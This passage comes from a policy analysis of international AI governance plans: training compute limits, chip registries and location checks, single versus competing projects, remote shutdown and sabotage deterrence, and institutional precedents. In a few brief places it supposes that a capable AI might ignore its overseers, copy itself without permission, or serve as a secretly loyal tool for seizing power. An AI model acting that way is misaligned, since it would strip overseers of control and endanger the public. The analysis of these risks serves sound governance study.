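| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |

MAGIC's limit would have stopped most of the important models since 2023. Counting only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI had found over 30 by mid-2025. The weights of some of these, including Llama 3.1, are free for anyone to download, and a ban on training would not remove the copies people already have.

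MacAskill's limit would have stopped none of the models in the table. At 40 per cent of capacity, a 90-day run would need about 320,000 H100s to reach it:

10^27 FLOP ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 320,000 chips

The largest data centres of 2026 can power that many. His treaty would therefore hold companies at roughly their 2026 level, whereas MAGIC would have pushed them back to before GPT-4.

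### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit on computation allows better models every year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency nearly triples each year. The rate is uncertain, and Epoch's range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

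Later estimates differ even more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year. That November, researchers at MIT argued that much of the measured gain appears only in very large models and that small ones have improved far more slowly. The following month, a rough analysis by the researcher Aaron Scher put the gain as high as 60 times. Some estimates in 2026 combined a threefold gain in training with another threefold gain from improvements after training, for a total of roughly ten times. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about whether to count better data and imitation of larger models, which also reduce the computing power needed for training.

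The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a limit lasts:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP buys GPT-4's ability | Limit needed in two years to block what 10^27 FLOP buys today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.1 years | 3 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 1 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 1 × 10^25 |
| 60 times | 9 months | 3 × 10^23 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b suggests that the slowest of these rates is too low. It came out 29 months after GPT-4, was trained with about a third of the computation that MAGIC would allow, and does better than the original GPT-4 on many reasoning tests, though it stores fewer facts. But it probably learned from larger OpenAI models, which MAGIC would have banned. A ban that held from the start might therefore also have slowed the progress of models under the computation limit.

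Both plans allow for lower limits later. This keeps dangerous models illegal, but it also extends the ban to more and more people. If MAGIC cut its limit threefold every year, it would reach 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years. A single H100 can perform that many operations in a month:

10^21 FLOP ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Governments can plausibly monitor a few dozen giant data centres, but not every office with one powerful chip. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a limit on computing may become unworkable as models get cheaper. A ban of this kind can delay development outside the facility by some years, and its supporters need a plan for using that time.

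### Enforcing a ban

Under MAGIC, member states would require cloud providers to refuse any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues note that providers already track the size of their customers' jobs for ordinary business reasons. The requirement would work well for start-ups that rent their computing, but Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so they would have to report their own runs.

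Governments would also need to know where the chips are. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a "chip directory", and Belfield describes a fuller version in his Secure Chips Agreement, which he models on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each advanced chip would have a unique number and a record of its owners, and the last recorded owner would be responsible if it went missing. Auditors could check a random sample, because a frontier run needs too many chips to hide easily. If 1 per cent of a company's chips had disappeared, for example, a check of 300 would very probably reveal it:

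1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted computer nearby would send the chip a coded request and time the response. If the chip had been smuggled from Europe to China, the response would arrive about 80 milliseconds late, because the signal would have to travel an extra 8,000 kilometres through fibre and back. That delay is much longer, and so easier to detect, than the few microseconds Belfield expects. A smuggler could slow the response but could not make the signal travel faster than light.

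Export controls on chips, designs and manufacturing equipment would be the main tool against countries outside the agreement. Belfield argues that these items are easier to control than nuclear technology. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The controls would be strongest in the first few years. Brundage points out that China is rapidly building its own supply chain and may compete more directly within several years. Chips made there would never enter the directory.

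Intelsat for AGI would also cut off all AI-related trade with countries that kept training large models without permission or attacked members. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a successful phase-out of a dangerous technology. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and no government expected the chemicals to decide a war. Once most products contain some AI, "AI-related trade" could also mean most trade, and cutting off a country as large as China would be very expensive for members.

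### Could China believe the promises?

Besides equity, Forethought's plan offers countries in good standing restricted access to the project's models through an API and the right to trade in AI products. To qualify, they must give up frontier training and not attack members. The members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty and to give them a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", a phrase the draft does not define.

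MAGIC would reserve its benefits for members but let every country join. The first benefits would probably be scientific and medical discoveries, because these are easy to share. Belfield leaves the terms for countries outside his partnership largely to future bargaining.

China is the hardest case for MacAskill's offer, because it has the most to give up. As a non-member it would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity, much the same as India. Members would vote on whether it was still in good standing, and it could not appeal their decision. The United States alone could apparently lower the limit on training runs, so China would be promising to obey a limit set by its main rival. The draft mentions the right to buy frontier chips only in its list of benefits for members.

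The promise about sovereignty is the least credible. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to far more capable systems, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government. The project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a similar system. It could then choose whether to give any of this power back. China would have to stop its programme before that point and rely on the members to keep their promise afterwards, when nobody could punish them for breaking it.

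This scenario is speculative, but the Chinese government could refuse the offer even if it thought the scenario unlikely. It would also know that Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and that Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Forethought recognises that countries facing such a project might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. It therefore calls for major benefits and credible reassurances for these countries. But it does not explain what would make the reassurances credible, and it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

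Belfield thinks admitting China would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage, and proposes giving it information instead. The partnership could share edited risk assessments, give notice of training runs and accept inspections. China could then be fairly confident about what the partnership was training, but not about what the United States would do with the finished model. It would have more reason to trust something it controlled, such as a data centre on its own territory or a share of the key to the weights. China could join MacAskill's project and buy votes, but only the founders would hold the keys and kill switches.

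China might still join temporarily. If it could not yet afford a run of 10^27 FLOP, it would give up little at first and could receive the agreement's benefits while its researchers improved their algorithms. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year and the limit unchanged, a run just below the limit after three years would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger today. China could then leave the agreement in a much stronger position.

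### What would happen to the companies

| Plan | The leading AI companies | Training outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Lose their main line of research; some staff may join | Illegal above the limit, except at MAGIC |
| Intelsat for AGI | One or more work under contract; others may buy non-voting equity | Banned, or allowed with approval above 10^27 FLOP |
| Allied Public-Private Partnership | Become partners, or license its models | Legal, but increasingly without the newest chips |
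| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | Gradually combine their efforts | Legal at first; smaller projects stay outside |
| Oxford blueprint and European plan | Continue as competitors | Unrestricted |

Belfield has thought most about why companies would cooperate. He considers nationalisation very unlikely, since buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke long lawsuits. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and much of that value depends on expected profits from AI. A government that took those profits could crash the stock market.

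Belfield prefers an arrangement like that of the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several allied countries. Companies in the partnership could adapt its models and sell access to them in their own countries under licence. But the F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns, as Belfield admits, and a facility racing against private competitors could not tolerate either.

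The choice of contractor in Intelsat for AGI would have a decisive effect on AI companies. If the project hired Anthropic, for instance, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models but would need permission to train much larger ones. Even Anthropic would give up its most valuable future product for a fee and perhaps some equity, because the project would own the new models. The draft offers no compensation to the companies that weren't chosen, so they would have strong reason to fight the treaty in Congress.

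Brundage proposes bringing the companies together in small steps. One might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Companies could also sign contracts that took effect only once enough others had signed. The companies would need special permission under antitrust law, which has no general exception for safety. He expects some to join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, or because they think it is right. These steps would protect a company from being the only one to commit, but they would do less to persuade a clear leader, which would be sharing its methods with competitors that had less to offer in return.

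### The dispute over a single project

Supporters of a single project mainly want time to fix safety problems. A company that pauses to do this may lose its lead to a rival that does not. MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause at the right moment could be hugely valuable, and he would accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers had more control over the process. Brundage adds that with a large enough lead, small competitors could not catch up even if they ignored safety.

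Sastry and colleagues' argument that one developer may be safer than ten can be put in numbers. Suppose five developers each had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

A single project would then be safer as long as its risk stayed below 9.6 per cent. In practice the companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes, so their combined risk would be lower and the single project would have to meet a stricter standard. The argument also covers only accidents, not what the people in charge of a successful project might do with it.

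Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competitors have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct. Without them, a small group could more easily seize power using an AI system secretly loyal to them. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models widely and cheaply, while a monopoly could keep the best for itself. And a single project would probably work so closely with the US government that neither could easily restrain the other.

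Competition can improve safety as well. Companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals. If the facility were the only frontier project and relied on a safety method with a hidden flaw, nobody outside would have a comparable model that could reveal it.

The effect on security is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but thieves would also try harder. With several companies at about the same level, a thief can target whichever has the weakest security, which is a strong reason to merge them. But a successful theft from the single project could wipe out the lead that was the main reason for creating it.

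Forethought also doubts that a Western monopoly would slow the race with China. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to approve a pause. This is the most serious problem for the plans that leave China out. If China were nine months behind, the project could pause for only about nine months before it lost its lead, even if it had stopped its domestic competitors. Only a monopoly that included China would remove this limit, and MAGIC is the only plan that depends on such a monopoly.

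Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Belfield describes the change as "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and expects rising costs to reduce the number anyway. By his own judgement, the partnership he proposes ranks above both private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, but below both on feasibility. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

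MacAskill's main answer is to have several democracies oversee the project, so that the others could resist if one government became authoritarian. Brundage would keep the computing in one project but spread decisions among governments and the public, perhaps leaving some to randomly chosen citizens. Another suggestion is to restrict the central project to training the base model, while many companies compete to adapt and sell it.

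These are good ideas, but they would work only as long as the project obeyed its rules. Competing companies limit each other's power whether or not they want to, whereas a monopoly with a very capable AI might decide to ignore its overseers. MacAskill also names concentrated power as one of his main hesitations. The case for a single project is strongest if a hurried AI developer is much more dangerous than a powerful government, and nobody has good evidence on how the two dangers compare. If governments do merge the companies, they should at least keep several independent safety teams, each with full access to the model and the right to publish its warnings.

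### A monopoly backed by threats

In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed restraining such a monopoly with force as well as rules. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier chips at a few remote sites, where it would develop advanced models and monitor how people used them. It would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. A minority of its members, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down the chips remotely. As a last resort, individual states could bomb a site, and its distance from cities would limit deaths.

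The proposal extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It addresses China's problem better than MacAskill's promises do, because China would have some power to act if the others broke their word. A captured or corrupt organisation would also face the threat of sabotage.

But the switches would not work on chips that a country had built in secret, and bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere. The writer also wants states to announce roughly what would lead them to attack, while keeping the exact threshold ambiguous. This might discourage reckless projects, but a nuclear-armed government could misjudge the threshold or treat a strike on its data centre as the start of a war. The writer argues that a race for AI dominance would create this danger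 anyway. That is possible, but a formal threat could also bring the crisis forward. The United States would have to let a minority of other countries, possibly including China and Russia, switch off the chips it depended on, and it is very unlikely to agree while its companies are in the lead.

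## Whether it could be built in time, and what could be done instead

A joint facility has to open while it can still influence important decisions about advanced AI. How soon it could open depends mostly on diplomacy, because data centres can be built quickly once the owner has power, permits and chips. In 2024, xAI built the first part of its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days. None of the three precedents went from a first proposal to a working machine in less than four years.

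### How long the precedents took

| Institution | First proposal | Founding agreement signed | First working machine | Proposal to agreement | Agreement to machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | August 1957 (a small accelerator) | 3 years 7 months | 4 years 1 month |
| ITER | November 1985 | November 2006 | 2034 (planned) | 21 years | About 28 years |
| Intelsat | Autumn 1960 | August 1964 | April 1965 (Early Bird) | Just under 4 years | 8 months |

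CERN's founders signed their convention slightly sooner after the first proposal than Intelsat's founders signed theirs, although Intelsat has a reputation for speed. CERN's founders also started work before their convention was ready. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement 26 months after de Broglie's proposal, by Seifert's count. Builders broke ground near Geneva in May 1954, four months before the convention took effect, and CERN's first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, followed in 1959.

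ITER's partners took 21 years to sign an agreement to build it. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, the remaining partners redesigned the reactor to roughly halve its cost, and the partners then disagreed about the site. When they signed in 2006, they expected to produce the first plasma in 2016 and to spend about €5 billion on construction. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034 and experiments with the full fusion fuel in 2039. The cost has passed €20 billion. The 2034 machine will be more complete than the one planned for 2016, so the two dates are not strictly comparable, but a delay of about 18 years is still very long.

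Intelsat gained its advantage after the agreement was signed, because Comsat had already ordered the satellite. Comsat had also raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money, according to Forethought, so nobody had to wait for foreign parliaments to approve funding.

The talks themselves were fairly quick because the American government negotiated with a small group first, expecting developing countries to accept the terms later. The founders also saved time by signing interim terms and leaving their hardest disagreements to a promised renegotiation. Talks on the permanent agreement took about twice as long. They opened in February 1969, when Intelsat had more than sixty members, and needed three conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group to agree on a text in May 1971. The agreement did not take effect until February 1973.

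The Europeans had little reason to hold out in 1964. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The US government was also in a hurry. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and he accepted a plan that included a moon landing and a global satellite system. Even so, American officials and Congress did not settle who should own the American part until August 1962.

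American allies are similarly weak in AI, which might help them agree quickly to a US-led project. The other conditions are harder to repeat. Kennedy's government wanted an international system for its propaganda value and needed foreign ground stations. It also created Comsat partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which then had only experimental satellites. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell the service that a joint AI project would provide. A new national company would have to displace them, and hiring one of them instead would give that company a stronger position than Comsat ever had.

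If governments started in January 2027 and kept to Intelsat's pace, a joint facility would begin work in mid-2031. At CERN's pace it would open in autumn 2034, and at ITER's in about 2075. The idea of a "CERN for AI" has gone without a founding agreement since Marcus's speech in 2017, which is already more than twice as long as CERN or Intelsat took to reach one.

AI developers move much faster than this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that length rises from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. That is a more than 270-fold increase in three years, less time than CERN's founders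 took to sign their convention. At the same average rate, it would grow about 42 times during a two-year negotiation like Intelsat's:

274^(2/3) ≈ 42

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the tasks are mostly in software, so the figure is not a general measure of intelligence. Even so, negotiators who wrote technical limits into a treaty at the start of such talks would probably have to revise them before the talks ended.

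A late start would hurt some plans much more than others. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would lose most of its purpose if a company built AGI first. A laboratory for bridge powers could open years behind the leaders and still give a hospital or a bank a model that no foreign government can switch off. Its founders could also save time by using existing law, as the seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative have done.

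### Whether AI has the conditions that produced CERN

Even a facility that could be built quickly would need governments willing to cooperate. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that CERN grew out of unique historical conditions and the nature of particle physics. He concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice.

Other accounts of CERN's founding mostly support him. CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* describes the founders as mostly Western Europeans who shared one discipline, included Nobel laureates and could enlist sympathetic diplomats. Science|Business adds that after the war their countries saw nuclear physics as essential to recovery and knew that none could match the superpowers alone. The United States also wanted CERN to succeed. Seifert suggests that American officials saw it as a way to tie West Germany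 to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, though he describes his account as a patchwork of inferences.

As when CERN was founded, European governments today fear dependence and need to pool money. But AI researchers disagree publicly about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and many of the best work for companies that pay them extremely well. CERN also had no commercial competitors, whereas companies already sell access to AI models for twenty dollars a month.

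Frazier would prefer a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which would regularly gather experts to agree on what AI systems can do and what dangers they pose. It would need less money than a laboratory, and its members could stay at their own institutions. He wants this research to come before regulation, and cites car safety as a warning because insurers and governments began crash testing only after many accidents had revealed the dangers. Companies have little commercial reason to study such risks early, so the work needs public money, expertise and independence.

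Much of what he wants now exists. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has published the International AI Safety Report since January 2025, and the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. These bodies can work faster than the IPCC, which takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment. But they can only inform governments. They can't guarantee access to American models for a country that fears losing it, or give a country the power to stop a training run.

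The best reply to Frazier is also in Seifert's history, which shows that CERN's own prospects looked poor at the time. The physicist Niels Bohr doubted that research on that scale was feasible, the British questioned the cost, and neither the French nor the Nordic plans included West Germany. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger of UNESCO spent years travelling around Europe to persuade governments. According to CERN Courier, more organisations like CERN are needed now, although they are likely to face nationalism over technology and possible capture by multinational companies.

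Determined campaigners might therefore create some of the missing conditions within Europe or among close allies. They would find this much harder with a facility that included both the United States and China, because rivals would have to share valuable secrets, which CERN's founders never had to do. Seifert himself calls CERN an outlier in diplomatic success.

### Which version would be worth having

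RAND's 2025 paper proposes testing its five concepts for a CERN for AI with Porter's five forces, a method that the business scholar Michael Porter published in 1979. The method considers the pressure an organisation faces from existing competitors, new competitors, suppliers, customers and substitutes. The aim is to help identify which concept would be most valuable, and what would make each one difficult to coordinate and set up.

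The test looks discouraging for the partnership of bridge powers that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed three months later. It would compete with companies that spend far more, and it would buy its chips from a few suppliers under American export control. Its customers could easily switch to another model, including some they could download for free. New competitors are the smallest of these problems, since few others can afford a frontier training run. The partnership would have to rely on its members' control over it, the one advantage its rivals cannot easily copy.

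A safety laboratory would face much less competition, because companies have little commercial reason to do the same work. But it would probably depend on those companies for models to study, and they could refuse access or provide it on poor terms. MAGIC would eliminate its competitors by law, but nearly every government would first have to pass that law.

Porter designed his method to explain profits, so it can undervalue a public institution. CERN, which gives away its results, would have looked like a very poor business in 1953. A government should be more willing to pay for research that companies neglect than for a product they already sell, which is one reason to favour the safety laboratory.

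### Red lines and inspectors

Critics who consider a joint facility a distraction want governments to agree on red lines first. These are things no developer may do, such as releasing a system that can copy itself without human permission. An international agency would then inspect developers, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

Their best argument is that AI safety suffers more from weak enforcement than from a lack of research. Unless its competitors paused, a new joint laboratory would be another developer in the race. Persuading the existing companies to merge would be harder than founding a regulator. The companies have also partly accepted the principle of regulation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading developers promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, a promise that a treaty would make binding. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic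 have since called for international oversight.

Nuclear governance began with an agency and added the treaty later, although supporters of this treaty-first approach often claim the opposite. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953 and it was founded in July 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. The IAEA took about as long to create as CERN's convention took to negotiate, and it gained the power to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries much later. Even then, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

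The ozone treaties are a better precedent. Governments signed a general convention in Vienna in March 1985, then set specific limits in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The limits took effect in 1989. An AI treaty could follow the same course, but its negotiators, like the founders of a joint facility, would first need to agree on a test for dangerous models.

Supporters of a joint facility can also reply that inspections would not end the race. Companies would still have strong incentives to approach a red line as quickly as possible and to dispute whether they had crossed it. Inspections would also require staff who understand the latest training methods, and a joint facility could train them.

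For a government worried mainly about safety, inspection still looks like the better place to start. An inspection agency doesn't need a giant data centre or an agreement on who owns a jointly built model. It would still be useful if governments later chose an exclusive project, because MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both need inspectors to enforce their bans.

### An agency alongside a joint project

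Belfield would build both. In his plan, national regulators would first require companies to show that a large training run was acceptably safe before starting it, as nuclear operators do before running a reactor. Auditors would then check how companies used their largest data centres. In one method he describes, they would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn nothing about the content of the computation.

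An International AI Agency would connect these national systems. It would begin by working with the AI safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 to test frontier models. Governments would use regular AI summits to agree on common safeguards, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections. Countries that failed to meet the safeguards could not import the newest chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also have to spread the benefits of the technology, which would give countries without a frontier industry a reason to join.

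Belfield mainly argues that control over computing power can support all these institutions, because countries and companies would accept oversight in return for advanced chips. He warns that building the institutions may take years or decades, but describes the process as incremental and notes that governments have already taken the first steps. Working incrementally lets governments learn from early mistakes, and a national reporting rule is useful even if no international agency follows.

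But small steps are easier to reverse. One starting point for the plan Belfield published in September 2024 was President Biden's executive order requiring companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That June, his administration renamed the American safety institute and narrowed its role to focus more on standards and competitiveness. No single election could undo CERN, although it was harder to set up than a network of national institutes.

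### Shares in the companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes an arrangement much closer to the present one. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Bostrom says he does not have very high conviction in the idea, but thinks it deserves comparison with the alternatives.

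In his most detailed example, a single company based in the United States has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, which would spread the profits widely. Only citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest up to perhaps 20 per cent per country. The American government could still block an unsafe product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

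Bostrom's strongest argument is that this arrangement relies on laws that already exist. Courts have enforced property rights for centuries, but nobody knows whether a newly designed international body would survive the strain of developing AGI. Investors would also have a personal interest in defending the company against seizure. He notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project today, and that one with staff from nearly 200 countries would find it hard to keep secrets.

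He also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. When a fraction p of the population shares everything equally and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so even an equally shared American project would score:

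1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. He expects taxes on the companies' profits to increase this advantage substantially, because governments in many countries would spend the money on their citizens.

The comparison turns out differently for an international project. Leave aside the 23 per cent of equity that MacAskill's project would sell, and suppose that every country outside the founding group qualified for a free stake and that all governments shared their stakes equally among their citizens. Americans would own 67.5 per cent of the remainder. The other founders, with about 5 per cent of the world's people, would own 19.5 per cent, and everyone else would own 13 per cent. The coefficient would be:

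1 − [0.907 × 0.13 + 0.051 × (0.13 + 0.325) + 0.042 × (0.325 + 1)] ≈ 0.80

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the free stakes would favour small countries and rich investors would probably buy much of the equity for sale, but it would probably still be below 0.90. By Bostrom's own measure, Intelsat for AGI would therefore spread ownership more widely than open investment, at least before taxes.

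The larger objection is that shareholders have little power against a government. If the American government broke its promise, a foreign investor could sue in an American court, but the government could use the AGI in the meantime. Bostrom would put some data centres in other countries so that those countries could seize them in return, and mentions a system that would let several parties act together to disable the hardware. These safeguards are much like MacAskill's and have much the same weaknesses. American law also lets the president block foreign investments on security grounds, and it is hard to imagine Congress allowing the Chinese government to own a fifth of America's leading AI company.

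Open investment has a major practical advantage over any joint facility because governments could begin immediately. A Norwegian or Singaporean state fund can buy shares without a treaty. The fund would get some of the profits and perhaps a few votes, but no right to inspect or stop a training run.

### What governments and companies chose in late 2026

Since September 2026, the leading companies and the American and Chinese governments have chosen lighter arrangements than any of these. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's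 suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, which is what Hausenloy and colleagues wanted from MAGIC, and they would not need a new site. Their value depends on what they are allowed to see and whom they can tell. A company's voluntary pledge to admit evaluators gives them no legal power to stop a training run, and the company could withdraw the pledge when an evaluator became inconvenient. Governments could strengthen the arrangement considerably by choosing the evaluators and requiring companies to admit them.

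On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also gives other countries no role, although their citizens use the same models and would face many of the same dangers.

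After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

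By November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue was under way. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange may be the most useful part of the dialogue. If American and Chinese experts could agree on how to tell that a model is dangerous, red lines, host agreements and rules for stopping a training run would have the measurement they all lack.

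The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an encouraging precedent for the incident channel. Rivals can evidently agree to warn each other long before they allow regular inspections. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they didn't sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each side's inspectors regularly visit the other's missile sites, until 1987.

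Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That seems to rule out an inspection agency with real powers while he is president, and probably a joint facility with a strong council too.

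None of these announcements mentions a shared training site. The European Future AI Initiative, launched on 2 December, is the closest any group of governments has come to one, and it includes neither the United States nor China. A site serving both countries would also need hardware that the United States is reluctant to sell. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
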